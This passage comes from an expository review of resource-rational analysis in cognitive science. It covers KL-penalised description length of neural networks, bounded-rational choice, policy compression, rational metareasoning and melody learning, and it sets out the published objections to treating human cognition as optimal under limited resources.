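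This is about ten times the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. It is also more than the 32 bits per parameter in a full-precision file, so it can't be the shortest description. One reason the figure is too high is that random directions usually miss the few along which the parameters can move a long way without changing the network's behaviour, so the method underestimates A. The prior may also contribute, because under a normal distribution a parameter ten standard deviations from the mean adds about 50 nats.

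Comparisons between networks are more informative. The estimated description length of Pythia 31M rose throughout training. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training images and badly on a separate set. By the end of training, this classifier had a longer description than a normal one, as expected if overfitting requires storage.

### Singular learning theory

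Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter values give the same predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used the theory in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* to extend the minimum description length principle to neural networks.

In their code, a network's message is shorter if a larger volume of parameter space behaves like it. This corresponds to −ln p(A) with a uniform prior. With n examples, the sender needs to specify the parameters only up to an error of about 1/n, and the number of nats this takes grows as

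λ · ln n

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted error falls. If a model has d parameters that all matter independently, λ is d/2. With two such parameters and n = 1,000,000 examples, λ · ln n is 13.8 nats. If one of the parameters has no effect, λ is 1/2 and λ · ln n is 6.9 nats.

λ gives only the rate of growth and leaves out a constant, so it isn't enough to determine how many nats a network needs. The proof also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly.

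Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss rose by 0.5, and compared the number of values needed with an estimate of λ. Models with a larger λ were harder to compress, and over much of training the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.98), although they left some checkpoints out of the fit.

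Liam Carroll and colleagues used the same theory in 2025 to derive odds similar to those of Wurgaft and colleagues for transformers that learn linear regression. Their measure of complexity depends on the network's design, which is an advantage over using the length of a Python program. But they could not calculate it for the memorising and generalising predictors, so they could make only qualitative predictions.

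The two ways of measuring volume give different rates of shrinkage. When Scherlis and Belrose tightened the permitted change in outputs, the region shrank as fast as if every parameter mattered, but estimates of λ for trained networks consistently imply slower shrinkage. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from defining the region by the network's outputs instead of its loss, or from their normal prior. Networks trained under a fixed KL budget could help to settle this, because their description length under a known prior is recorded and either method could be checked against it.

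## Limits on actions, perception and computing time

The KL divergences so far have compared two distributions over a network's parameters. The formula can also compare other distributions, and researchers use it to limit how far an agent's actions depart from its habits, or how closely they depend on what it perceives. These equations look much like the ones for storage, but they measure different quantities.

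### A price on departing from the default

An agent that doesn't think about a choice still does something. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe this with a default distribution over actions, p₀. Thinking changes p₀ into a new distribution p, and the agent pays for the change. If U(a) is the utility of action a, the agent maximises

E_p [ U(a) ] − β · KL(p‖p₀)

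The algebra is the same as for parameters, with actions in place of parameter values and utility in place of the log-likelihood. The best p is

p*(a) = p₀(a) · e^(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With an even default, this is the softmax rule that many models of choice use.

Suppose there are two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and the default gives each a probability of one half.

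| Penalty weight β | Chance of the better action | KL (nats) | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 2 |

The last column comes from a simple procedure that Ortega and colleagues give for choosing with exactly these probabilities:

1. Draw an action from the default.
2. Accept it with probability e^((U(a) − U*)/β), where U* is the highest utility available.
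3. If you reject it, draw again.

At β = 0.25, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 1.8% of the time. It stops at the first action it accepts without comparing all the options, much like Simon's house seller. The average number of draws is always at least e raised to the KL divergence, so an agent that departs further from its default has to search longer.

Adding options doesn't change how many an agent inspects on average, or the utility it gets, if the utilities are spread in the same way. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. By their formula, an agent with β = 0.02 inspects about 100 of them on average and gets a utility of about 0.98. It would also inspect about 100 if there were a billion policies.

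This connects the KL divergence to computing time only for an agent that searches by drawing options at random. An agent with a sorted list of options could pick the best one immediately, and its KL divergence from the default would be the same.

Ortega and colleagues also sharpen Simon's worry about agents that weigh utility against the effort of thinking. Weighing the two is a new problem, usually harder than the original, and solving it takes effort that the agent would also have to weigh, and so on without end. In their account, the agent never does this weighing and works on the original problem until something interrupts it. To an outside observer, the result looks like the solution to a penalised problem.

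The theory also covers a finding about ambiguity that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One box holds black and white balls in known proportions, say 50 of each, and another holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown mixture. When drawing a black ball wins $100, most people bet on the known box. If the winning colour changes to white, most of them still bet on the known box. No single belief about the unknown box explains both bets, because if black is less likely there than in the known box, white must be more likely.

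Ortega and colleagues allow β to be negative, which describes a chooser who acts as if an opponent could shift the odds against them but incurred a penalty for each nat of change. With β = −1, utilities measured in units of the prize, and all 101 mixtures equally probable, the unknown box is worth about $46 whichever colour wins, while the known box is worth $50. Here the KL divergence measures the chooser's distrust of their own beliefs, which has little to do with limited memory or time.

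### Perception and policy compression

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1959, gives the lowest number of bits needed to describe something with a given average error. The number of bits is called the rate, measured as the mutual information between the original and the description, and the average error is called the distortion. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of shrinking an image to a lower resolution without spoiling how it looks.

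Reporting a fair coin toss without errors takes 1 bit. If one report in ten may be wrong, 0.531 bits are enough, and if one in four may be wrong, 0.189 bits are enough. Guessing gives the wrong answer half the time, so the first 0.189 bits remove half of the errors and the other 0.811 bits remove the rest.

In models of perception, the original is the world and the description is what the perceiver takes in. George Miller's 1956 review of short-term capacity contains a classic example. Listeners identifying tones by pitch conveyed at most about 2.5 bits per tone, enough to tell about six tones apart. When the experimenter used a dozen or more tones, listeners made more confusions but conveyed no more information.

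Policy compression applies the same idea to the step from perception to action. A state is the information about a situation that matters for reward, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* measures the cost of a policy by the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) · ln [ π(a|s) / P(a) ]

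P(s) is how often each state occurs, and P(a) is how often the agent takes each action overall. The penalty is therefore an average KL divergence, as in the theory of Ortega and colleagues, but the default is the agent's own average behaviour. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward, the best policy is proportional to P(a) · e^(Q(s,a)/β). Since P(a) depends on the policy, a modeller solves the equation by repeated substitution.

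Suppose the bus is the quicker way to work on 80% of days and the train on the other 20%. An app shows which is quicker, and the commuter gets 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, a commuter following the best policy takes the bus on 98% of the days when the bus is quicker, but also on 53% of the days when the train is quicker. If the default were an even split between bus and train, the commuter would take the bus on only 12% of the days when the train is quicker. At β = 1, the best policy is to take the bus every day and ignore the app.

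A limit on policy complexity explains why people repeat their usual actions when the situation calls for something else. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* reports experiments in which people learned to press keys in response to stimuli. Models with policy compression generally fitted their choices better than standard reinforcement-learning models and one with added working memory.

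In data from 91 people learning key presses and 1,000 players of an online task-switching game, rewards were mostly close to the best possible for each person's policy complexity. But people with the simplest policies earned less than the theory allows, so a limit on the information used in each decision can't be the only cause of the shortfall.

### Bits per decision and bits in storage

Policy complexity measures how many bits pass from state to action each time the agent decides, while the KL penalty on parameters measures how many bits describe the decision rule. The two quantities can differ greatly.

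Suppose a state is a string of 20 zeros and ones, with all 1,048,576 strings equally likely, and two agents answer "yes" or "no" to each string. The first uses a parity rule, answering "yes" if the number of ones is odd. The second looks up its answer in a table filled in by coin tosses, one for each string. Both answer "yes" about half the time, and the state fully determines the answer, so both use about one bit of information about the state per decision. The parity rule can be stored as one short sentence, but a typical table takes about a million bits because random tosses can't be compressed.

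| Rule for 20-digit strings | Bits per decision | Bits to store the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 0 | A handful |
| Parity | 1 | A handful |
| Random table | 1 | About 1,000,000 |
| Repeat the string | 20 | A handful |

The last rule, copying, is the opposite case. It is easy to describe, but its output depends on every digit of the input. An experimenter who estimates that a person uses one bit per decision therefore cannot tell from this how much the person has stored.

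"A handful" assumes a language that can express the rule briefly. The hand-built parity network of Shaw and colleagues took about 870 bits.

Suppose instead that the limit is on perception, and the agent can take in only 19 of the 20 digits. The missing digit decides whether the number of ones is odd, so an agent with the parity rule can only guess. An agent with the random table has two possible entries left. They agree half the time, which makes the answer certain, and otherwise the agent guesses, so it is right 75% of the time. Losing a digit therefore reduces accuracy more with the parity rule, even though that rule is far simpler to store.

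### Bits needed to learn

An agent also has to acquire information before it can store or use it. Arumugam and colleagues measure how much information an agent needs to act well. Learning everything about the environment would take as many bits as the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the environment, which can be infinite. Finding the best action takes no more bits than the entropy of its beliefs about which action is best. If the agent accepts a slightly worse action, it needs even fewer bits, and rate-distortion theory gives the minimum.

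For example, suppose there are 1,024 slot machines. Half of them pay nothing, one pays a dollar, and the rest pay 99 cents. The player doesn't know which are which.

| What the player wants to know | Bits |
|---|---|
| What every machine pays | About 1,028 |
| Which machine pays a dollar | 10 |
| One machine that pays at least 99 cents | 1 |

A player who tries machines at random needs about two tries to find one that pays at least 99 cents, and about 512 to find the best.

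A learning procedure with a low KL penalty can still gather a lot of information. The instruction "try every machine and write down what it pays" is simple, but an agent following it would eventually collect all 1,028 bits.

Arumugam and colleagues turn their theory into an algorithm by starting from Thompson sampling. Their agent draws many possible environments from its beliefs, then computes a policy that trades off reward against the mutual information between environments and actions. They tested it with three options whose expected rewards were −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty on information was small (β below 0.1 reward per nat), the agent behaved like a Thompson sampler. At intermediate values of β, it concentrated on the option with the highest expected reward.

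Binz and Schulz's networks showed the same shift as their storage limits tightened, so in a person the shift could come from less storage or from a larger penalty on making actions depend on beliefs.

When β, the weight on the information penalty, rose above about 10, the agent of Arumugam and colleagues chose more and more at random. This likely came from the algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and improves them over a fixed number of steps. When β is high, each step changes them very little. An agent with more time to compute would settle on the option with the highest expected reward. Arumugam and colleagues instead explain that the penalty had become too high for the agent even to exploit the best option, but always choosing that option requires no information about which environment is the real one, so it incurs no penalty at any β.

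### Computing time

A short program can take a very long time to run. A program that plays chess by checking every possible continuation needs only a few dozen lines beyond the rules of the game. A computer that checked a billion variations per second would take about 32 million years to check the 10²⁴ that Simon estimated. A KL limit on parameters would allow this program and forbid a faster one that stores a lot of chess knowledge.

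Rational metareasoning is a theory from artificial intelligence about which computations are worth doing. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, use it to model how people choose between strategies. Each strategy has a value of computation:

value = expected utility of the result − γ · expected time

The penalty per unit of time, γ, is the reward the person could otherwise earn in that time. It is easier to justify than the penalty per nat, because people can estimate it from how quickly they have been earning rewards.

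Lieder and Griffiths tested the theory by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Both take only a few lines to describe, but in the worst case merge sort's running time grows much more slowly with the length of the list. For a list in reverse order, cocktail sort makes 496 comparisons with 32 numbers and 2,016 with 64, while merge sort makes at most 129 and 321. But cocktail sort finishes after a few sweeps if the list is almost in order. People also took nearly six times as long to make each comparison in merge sort.

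After 11 practice rounds, participants chose a sorting method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long lists that were nearly in reverse order, where it was faster, but for only 30% of the long lists and 27% of the short lists that were nearly sorted, where it was slower. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the better method. The model predicted 70.5%, while most of the older models, which learn the strategy that works best on average, predicted that people would fail to adapt.

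The model avoids the endless regress because the person learns to predict each strategy's running time and reward from easily seen features, such as the length of a list, instead of working them out in full. Lieder and Griffiths estimate that a brain could make this prediction in a fraction of a second.

Time limits can also produce the simple decision rules that Binz and colleagues attribute to limited storage. In a 1988 experiment by John Payne and colleagues, people chose between gambles, sometimes with only 15 seconds to decide. Under time pressure, they looked more at the most probable outcome and less at the others. Lieder and Griffiths simulated this experiment with ten strategies, assuming that each elementary mental step takes one second and that time is worth $7 an hour. Time pressure made the simulated people about 30% more likely to use heuristics that consider one outcome at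 a time. The model had no limit on storage, and all ten strategies were available throughout.

Placing a high value on time could also explain why students with a higher fitted penalty weight chose faster in the alien experiments. Giving some of them a deadline would help test this.

### Melodies with a memory price and a search budget

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, put a limit on memory and a limit on computing into one model. They assume that people remember a melody as a short program. For the melody D E F B B B B, this could be "go up three notes from D, then repeat B four times". The learner prefers the program with the lowest value of

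number of wrong notes + β · description length

Two budgets limit the learner's search for a program. The search budget sets the average number of candidate programs the learner considers at each step, and the backtracking budget sets the average number of earlier decisions the learner can revise as more notes arrive. The actual numbers vary at random.

The learner also builds a library of programs that have been useful before. The library sets the prior probability p(program), and the description length is −log p(program). A phrase that is one of eight equally probable options in the library takes 3 bits. Describing the same phrase with basic operations, at a probability of 1 in 4,096, would take 12 bits. Because the learner acquires this prior from experience, the order in which someone hears melodies affects which later ones are easy to store. Zhou and colleagues do not account for the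 resources needed to maintain the library.

In their experiment, 96 people each learned five melodies online. The melodies used six different notes and came in segments about 15 notes long. Participants first copied a segment note by note and then played it from memory. After five segments, they made up a continuation.

Participants got 46% of notes wrong when playing from memory, compared with 83% for random guessing and 64% for a model that predicts each note from the one before. Their mistakes were far more often simplifications than repeats of earlier material or notes shifted in time or pitch. They also slowed down where the program-based model predicted that one small program ended and another began.

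Zhou and colleagues compared five models that differed in the kinds of programs they allowed and in their libraries. The model with one library for the current melody and another for all melodies was the best fit for 53 of the 96 people. A model with a single library was the best fit for 21, and a fixed grammar with no library was the best fit for 17. The two-library model also predicted the continuations best. Its predictions correspond to a probability of about 62% per note, compared with 37% for the model that uses only the previous note and 17% for guessing.

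The fitted limits explained partly different aspects of people's behavior. People with a lower memory penalty made fewer errors, and so did people with larger computing budgets, though that effect was smaller. Computing budgets also predicted how many notes people played in a run before pausing. People with a low memory penalty tended to have smaller search and backtracking budgets, but the correlations were weak (−0.24 and −0.20).

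These results don't show that both limits are necessary, because all five models had both. Zhou and colleagues fitted the limits to each person and did not vary them in the experiment. Their simulations also show that a search limit can have a similar effect to a memory limit. The fixed grammar did better with a small search budget than with a large one, because a learner who considers only a few candidates usually settles on a simple program. Simplification is therefore weak evidence of a memory limit unless the experimenter also knows how long the person searched.

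Zhou and colleagues suggest using time pressure or a second task to directly reduce how much computation people can do. They cite recent work in which time pressure made people rely more on combinations of things they had already learned, as their model predicts for a learner with less time to search. A similar test of the memory penalty would keep the time fixed and vary how many melodies people have to remember.

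## What resource-rational analysis claims, and the objections

Modellers reason about limits on storage, search and time in the same way. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives a general definition and a method for this kind of work. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a reply, and most of the objections below come from that exchange.

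### The definition

Suppose a person with brain B has to make a decision in environment E. The resource-rational strategy h* is the one, among the set H_B of strategies that the brain can run, with the largest value of

expected u(result) − expected cost(t, ρ, λ)

Here u(result) is the value of the decision or belief the strategy produces. The cost depends on the time t the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ it uses, and λ, the value the person could have gained by using those resources elsewhere.

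We can put invented numbers on the earlier choice between films. Picking the better film is worth 10 cents. Combining all the cues takes 8 seconds and is right 85% of the time. Relying on the best cue takes 2 seconds and is right 70% of the time. Guessing takes no time. The table gives the net value of each strategy in cents.

| Value of one second | All cues | Best cue | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
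| 0.1 cents | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 cents | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 cents | −3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Each strategy is best at some value of time. The set H_B is a separate restriction, because a strategy outside it is unavailable whatever the value of time. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, for example, that a brain can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem directly.

This definition comes from a broader one, in which the resource-rational mind is the biologically possible mind that leads to the best life on average. That version has no cost term, because the world keeps changing while the mind deliberates, so slow thinking makes the life worse. The cost term appears when the modeller splits the life into single decisions and has to account for the time each one takes from the others. In a third version, the person doesn't know exactly which environment they are in, so the best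 strategy is the one with the highest average result across the environments that fit what they know.

### Where the method came from

John Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, starts with a person's goals and the structure of their environment. The modeller makes as few assumptions as possible about computational limits, derives the best behaviour, tests it against experiments and revises the assumptions if the predictions don't match the results. The method predicts what people do but doesn't describe the procedure they use.

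Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian approached the problem from artificial intelligence in 1995. Under their theory of bounded optimality, a program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better in the same environment. On a slow chess computer with ten seconds per move, the bounded-optimal program might be one that plays decent moves quickly. A program that needs a year to find perfect moves would lose every game on time. The standard is attainable by definition, because the best program is chosen from those the machine can run.

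Lieder and Griffiths put the brain in place of the machine and turn Anderson's procedure into five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of cognition solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use, the cost of the resources they need, and the value of a more accurate answer.
3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
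5. Revise the first two steps and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

The modeller can stop at the last step even if people still do much worse than the model. This matters because a modeller who always revised the costs until the model fitted could never conclude that anyone was irrational.

### A method, a description or a standard

Researchers use this framework to make three claims of different strength.

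The weakest claim for resource-rational analysis is that it's a good way to come up with hypotheses. Lieder and Griffiths fall back on this claim in their reply to commentators, saying they "are not arguing that the human mind is (resource) rational". They agree with the commentator Dobromir Rahnev that the method couldn't prove people resource-rational even if they were, and that its successes show only that it is useful. Its best success is probably a heuristic that nobody had described before. A computer search for the best strategy in a gambling task found that, when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the rest, you should look only at what each gamble pays for that outcome and take the first that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people do this in the kind of problem where it is optimal. To judge the method fairly, we would also need to know how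 often it fails. Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers may leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished, though they have seen no evidence of it.

A stronger claim is that minds actually work this way. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes computational rationality, a research tradition that treats apparently irrational behaviour as the product of rational techniques running on limited resources. Testing this claim requires measuring how close people come to the optimum under the limits they actually have. In one study of planning that Lieder and Griffiths cite, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. Whether 86% is impressive depends on what a careless strategy would have scored. People aren't always close to the optimum. In simple perceptual judgements, they gather more evidence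 than they should before answering.

The strongest claim is about how a limited agent ought to think. Lieder (2020), summarising his doctoral thesis, redefines human rationality as using strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths propose redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic or probability theory. Yet elsewhere in the same article they deny offering a new standard for assessing human judgement.

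The philosopher Matteo Colombo noticed both statements and asked what justifies the standard. Philosophers have several arguments for maximising expected utility. "Dutch book" arguments, for example, show that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Colombo doubts that such arguments also justify resource rationality, and the Dutch book argument seems to count against it. Keeping all your beliefs consistent takes a lot of computation, so a resource-rational person may well have beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit.

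Lieder and Griffiths reply that their standard is justified by expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind gets the most utility it can in the long run. This is a better argument, but it only covers someone who will face the range of situations the modeller averaged over. Colombo also asked how far a person can fall short of the standard before it counts as an error, since even a resource-rational person has to use rough rules for choosing between strategies. Lieder and Griffiths don't give a threshold, but they recommend judging people relative to their own goals, limits and surroundings, and stating which kind of rationality is at issue.

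Experiments can't show that people ought to meet a standard, but applying a standard to a particular person requires data about that person. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a memory technique that is designed for people who can hold seven items in mind and might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. The descriptive claim also has practical uses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some proposals for aligning AI systems with human interests rely on resource rationality, because people have limited cognitive abilities. For example, if you choose a film by its rating alone, a system that ignored your limits might wrongly conclude that you don't care who directed it.

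### Who does the optimising

Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argued in 1999 that optimising under constraints takes even more knowledge and computation than ordinary optimising. To pick the right column in the film table, you would need to know how accurate each strategy is, how long it takes and what your time is worth, and working this out would take longer than combining the cues. This leads to the endless regress that Ortega and colleagues describe.

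Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never solve this problem in their heads. They contrast their theory with George Stigler's 1961 model, in which shoppers weigh the savings from visiting another shop against the time it takes. In their account, evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good rule, and the person only has to apply it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) draws a related distinction between managing effort within a task and improving learning across tasks.

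The networks of Binz and his colleagues avoid the regress because training does all the optimising before they play. A person could avoid it the same way only if equivalent optimising had already happened in their past.

Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford point out that nobody can be certain of the statistics of their environment after a finite amount of experience, so learning may never reach the optimum, even in the long run. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation is limited. They expect it to fall short in new environments, in rare situations, where mistakes have no serious consequences, and where many strategies do almost equally well, since there is then little pressure to find the best. This last case may be common in the KL models. In the ten-measurement example, a learner who loosened its limit from β = 1 to β = 0.1 doubled its storage but removed less than a twentieth of the loss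 it had started with.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that people make grave mistakes in everyday life. People drive drunk and die taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. These mistakes are serious enough for natural selection to act on them. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a resource-rational system does as well as it can on average across the situations it is adapted to, so it will sometimes decide too hastily and sometimes think for too long. This is correct, but it means that no single blunder can count against the theory. A critic would have to show that a kind of mistake is so frequent and so harmful that another strategy available to people would have been better overall.

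One of Davis and Marcus's examples is the method of loci, in which you remember a list by imagining each item at a place along a familiar route. With practice, an ordinary person can recall far more this way. The instructions take two sentences. If people's memory were poor because they lacked room to store procedures, such a short and useful procedure should be among the first they stored. Most people don't use it, which suggests that they are limited by experience, having never come across it or never practised it. A defender of the storage explanation could say that the instructions are short only in English, and that the procedure takes many more bits in the brain's own code.

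Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by having something interrupt the agent. In their formal version, the agent produces a series of plans, each the best for some level of penalty on deliberation. An outside event determines which penalty applies, and the agent learns this only when it has to stop, so it can plan without knowing its own limits.

A learner that stops training early might have the same strategy as one with a small storage budget, but only if learning passes through the best small solutions on its way to the large ones. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers did something like this, generalising with a short program first and memorising later. In Shaw and colleagues' parity networks, training never found the short solution, so stopping it earlier wouldn't have helped.

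### Any behaviour is optimal for some cost

Ortega and colleagues remark in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that it optimises. The objective need only assign no penalty to what the person did and a very large penalty to everything else. Davis and Marcus raise a similar objection about the brain, that its architecture must have allowed whatever it does.

Real models aren't that flexible. In the film example, suppose the modeller can adjust only the value of time. Taking 5 seconds to reach 70% accuracy is then irrational at every positive value of time, because relying on the best cue is just as accurate and takes 2 seconds. Flexibility becomes a problem when the modeller can add a second cost, perhaps for memory or attention, to explain the extra 3 seconds.

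Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the examples Lieder and Griffiths review use a different limit in each domain. Models of decisions minimise time, models of memory minimise memory, and models of reasoning minimise the number of variables. They propose a single limit for every domain, the capacity of an information channel, which rate-distortion theory describes. Lieder and Griffiths doubt that one limit is enough, because running out of time is different from running out of working memory. They argue instead that a modeller should measure the limit independently where possible, and otherwise judge the model by how well it predicts things it wasn't fitted to.

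A model by Edward Vul and colleagues does fairly well by this rule. Faced with two options that pay off at random, people often choose each one about as often as it pays, although always choosing the better one would earn more. Vul's group assumed that people decide by mentally simulating outcomes, and that each simulation takes time. Under these assumptions, deciding after a single simulation is optimal when acting takes no more than three times as long as simulating. The model predicts that people will run more simulations when the stakes rise, and so choose more consistently. Other experiments have found that people do shift towards the better option as the pay increases.

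Measuring a limit independently is harder. Cvetomir Dimov notes that even the simplest behaviour involves most of the mind, so an experiment never isolates one component. He recommends taking the limits from a model of the whole cognitive system, such as ACT-R, which researchers have tested on hundreds of tasks. Lieder and Griffiths add that a modeller who assumes the strategy is optimal can work backwards to the limit. This is fine for generating hypotheses, but it can't support the claim that minds are resource-rational, because it assumes that they are.

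An exchange about a weight illusion shows how easily researchers can build a rational model after the fact. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment with three boxes that look the same, one weighing 250 grams and the other two 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone, and then all three together, report that the single box feels heavier. Mandelbaum and colleagues argue that no rational process should conclude that a part weighs more than the whole.

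In reply, Lieder and Griffiths built a Bayesian model that accounts for the illusion. It estimates volume and density separately from noisy evidence, pulls both towards typical values, and multiplies them. For example, if the single box has an estimated volume of 1.75 boxes and a density of 212 grams per box, and the stack has 2.25 and 139, the model estimates 371 grams for the single box and 313 for the stack. The explanation is neat, but they found it after they knew the result, so it isn't much support unless the model also predicts a new illusion.

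Mandelbaum and colleagues' other example is harder for a storage limit to explain. In a 1975 study, some believers read a fake news report that early Christian letters had exposed the Bible as a fraud. Those who accepted the report then believed more strongly that Jesus was the son of God. In the ten-measurement example, a tighter KL limit moves the learner's estimate closer to the prior but never past it. So if people's beliefs regularly move away from the evidence, a KL limit on the beliefs themselves can't be the reason. Lieder and Griffiths point to earlier models in which such shifts are rational, for instance because people doubt the source, but Mandelbaum and colleagues chose this study because the believers whose faith grew stronger had accepted the report.

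### The researcher chooses the problem

A biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres and wants to predict the length of the next one. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* uses this example to show that the optimal prediction depends on how long insects of other species tend to be. Suppose that lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and that species averages have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The best prediction is then 13.8 centimetres. If the mean of the species averages were 20 instead, the best prediction would be 15.1. A psychologist who observes someone answering 15 therefore can't call this an error without knowing what insects that person has met.

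Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell think the difficulty goes deeper than finding the right numbers, because the hard part is representing the environment. They compare resource-rational analysis to explaining a cash register, whose programmer defined its problem in advance by deciding that key presses stand for prices. People have to work out for themselves what their problem is. They represent the same situation in different ways and improve their representations as they go, much as scientists do.

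Henry Cowles and Jamie Kreiner describe a historical example. Between about 350 and 950, wealthy Christians in western Europe gave land and money to found hundreds of monasteries. They believed they would get the wealth back in the afterlife, and they also gained political standing by showing concern for the poor. Some of their heirs thought the gifts were a terrible use of resources. Before centuries of preaching, most landowners wouldn't have seen whether to make such gifts as a decision at all.

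Lieder and Griffiths reply that flexible representation is itself a resource, and that a modeller could analyse how people use it efficiently. So far this is a proposal for future models. Meta-learning needs only examples of problems, but someone still has to choose them and code each one as a list of cues, rewards or shapes. Training networks on tasks generated by a language model makes the choice of problems less arbitrary, but the problems still come already coded.

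### When nobody can find the optimum

A problem is intractable if the computing time for an exact solution grows so fast with the problem's size that larger cases cannot be solved in practice. Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that many of the problems cognitive scientists suppose people solve are intractable. In a simple example from Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues, someone who reasons by probability about a game with three moves per player needs a table of 3ⁿ joint probabilities for n players, which is 9 entries for two players and 59,049 for ten.

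Resource-rational analysis is meant to avoid requiring more computation than a limited agent can perform. But someone or something still has to find the strategy the agent should use, and there may be far more strategies than situations. Four yes-or-no cues produce 16 situations, but there are 65,536 different rules for answering yes or no to them. Five cues allow about 4 billion rules, and six allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tested a billion rules per second would take about four seconds to test every rule for five cues and about 585 years for six.

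People don't have to search the whole list of strategies if the problem has structure they can exploit, and intractability results usually concern worst cases, which people may seldom meet. Still, van Rooij and colleagues have extended the intractability argument to evolution. Natural selection is also a search process, so if no process can find the best set of strategies in a reasonable time, evolution doesn't explain how people came to have it.

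Resource rationality is still well defined if nothing can find the best strategy, since that strategy exists anyway. But the descriptive claim has to become weaker. People's strategies would be good relative to the search that produced them, and how good would depend on the details of that search. Lieder and Griffiths come close to saying this when they write that people's heuristics shouldn't be expected to be perfectly resource-rational. For this reason, *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) studies what a computational procedure can carry out at all, rather than which departure from Bayesian inference is optimal.

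### One name for several limits

Ma and Woodford support the resource-rational programme but doubt that it is a single theory. Models that share its general principle can differ in how they measure performance, which resource is scarce, and how quickly the agent can reallocate that resource. The models of Binz and his colleagues use one combination of these choices.

| Choice | KL-limited networks | Other resource-rational models |
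|---|---|---|
| Good performance | Points or accurate predictions in a family of tasks | Information about the stimulus in general, as in models of early vision |
| Scarce resource | Bits to describe a learning procedure | Nerve signals, time, or bits used per decision |
| Form of the limit | A price β or a budget C | Either, or both together |
| When the agent adapts | Across many tasks, during training | From one second to the next, as with attention |

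The choice in each row affects what the model predicts. A visual system that keeps as much information as possible about every image will be slightly ill-suited to almost any particular task. A fixed limit on information and a penalty for using more of it lead to different behavior when the stakes rise. Evidence for one combination of choices is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, evidence that attention shifts efficiently between objects from moment to moment gives no reason to expect a cap on the length of learned procedures.

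Sampling models, in which people simulate a few outcomes, are the least obvious fit for resource-rational analysis. Ma and Woodford weren't sure that such models optimise any trade-off between performance and a resource. Lieder and Griffiths answer that in most of them the number of simulations maximises expected reward minus the cost of time, so the general definition covers them. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who had proposed a very similar method in 2009, are more worried about the cost term. If modellers can assign any cost they like to mental effort, they argue, the breadth of the definition becomes a weakness. They call for a theory of what effort costs and why.

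### What "optimal given C nats" takes

The claim about a KL-limited network is that its parameter distribution q has the lowest expected loss on a chosen set of tasks among all distributions in a chosen family, for a chosen network, with KL(q‖p) of at most C nats from a chosen prior p. To turn this into a claim about a person, a researcher has to replace each choice with a fact about that person.

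The most urgent objection concerns the prior, because the claim is empty if the prior can be chosen freely. Suppose the parameter values θ produce some behaviour, and the prior puts all its probability on θ. A q that also puts all its probability on θ has a KL of zero, and every other q has an infinite KL. The behaviour is therefore optimal for every finite budget, however badly it performs. Binz and his colleagues avoided this problem by taking general-purpose priors from machine learning and keeping them fixed while they fitted people's choices. But a prior fixed in advance can still be the wrong one for people.

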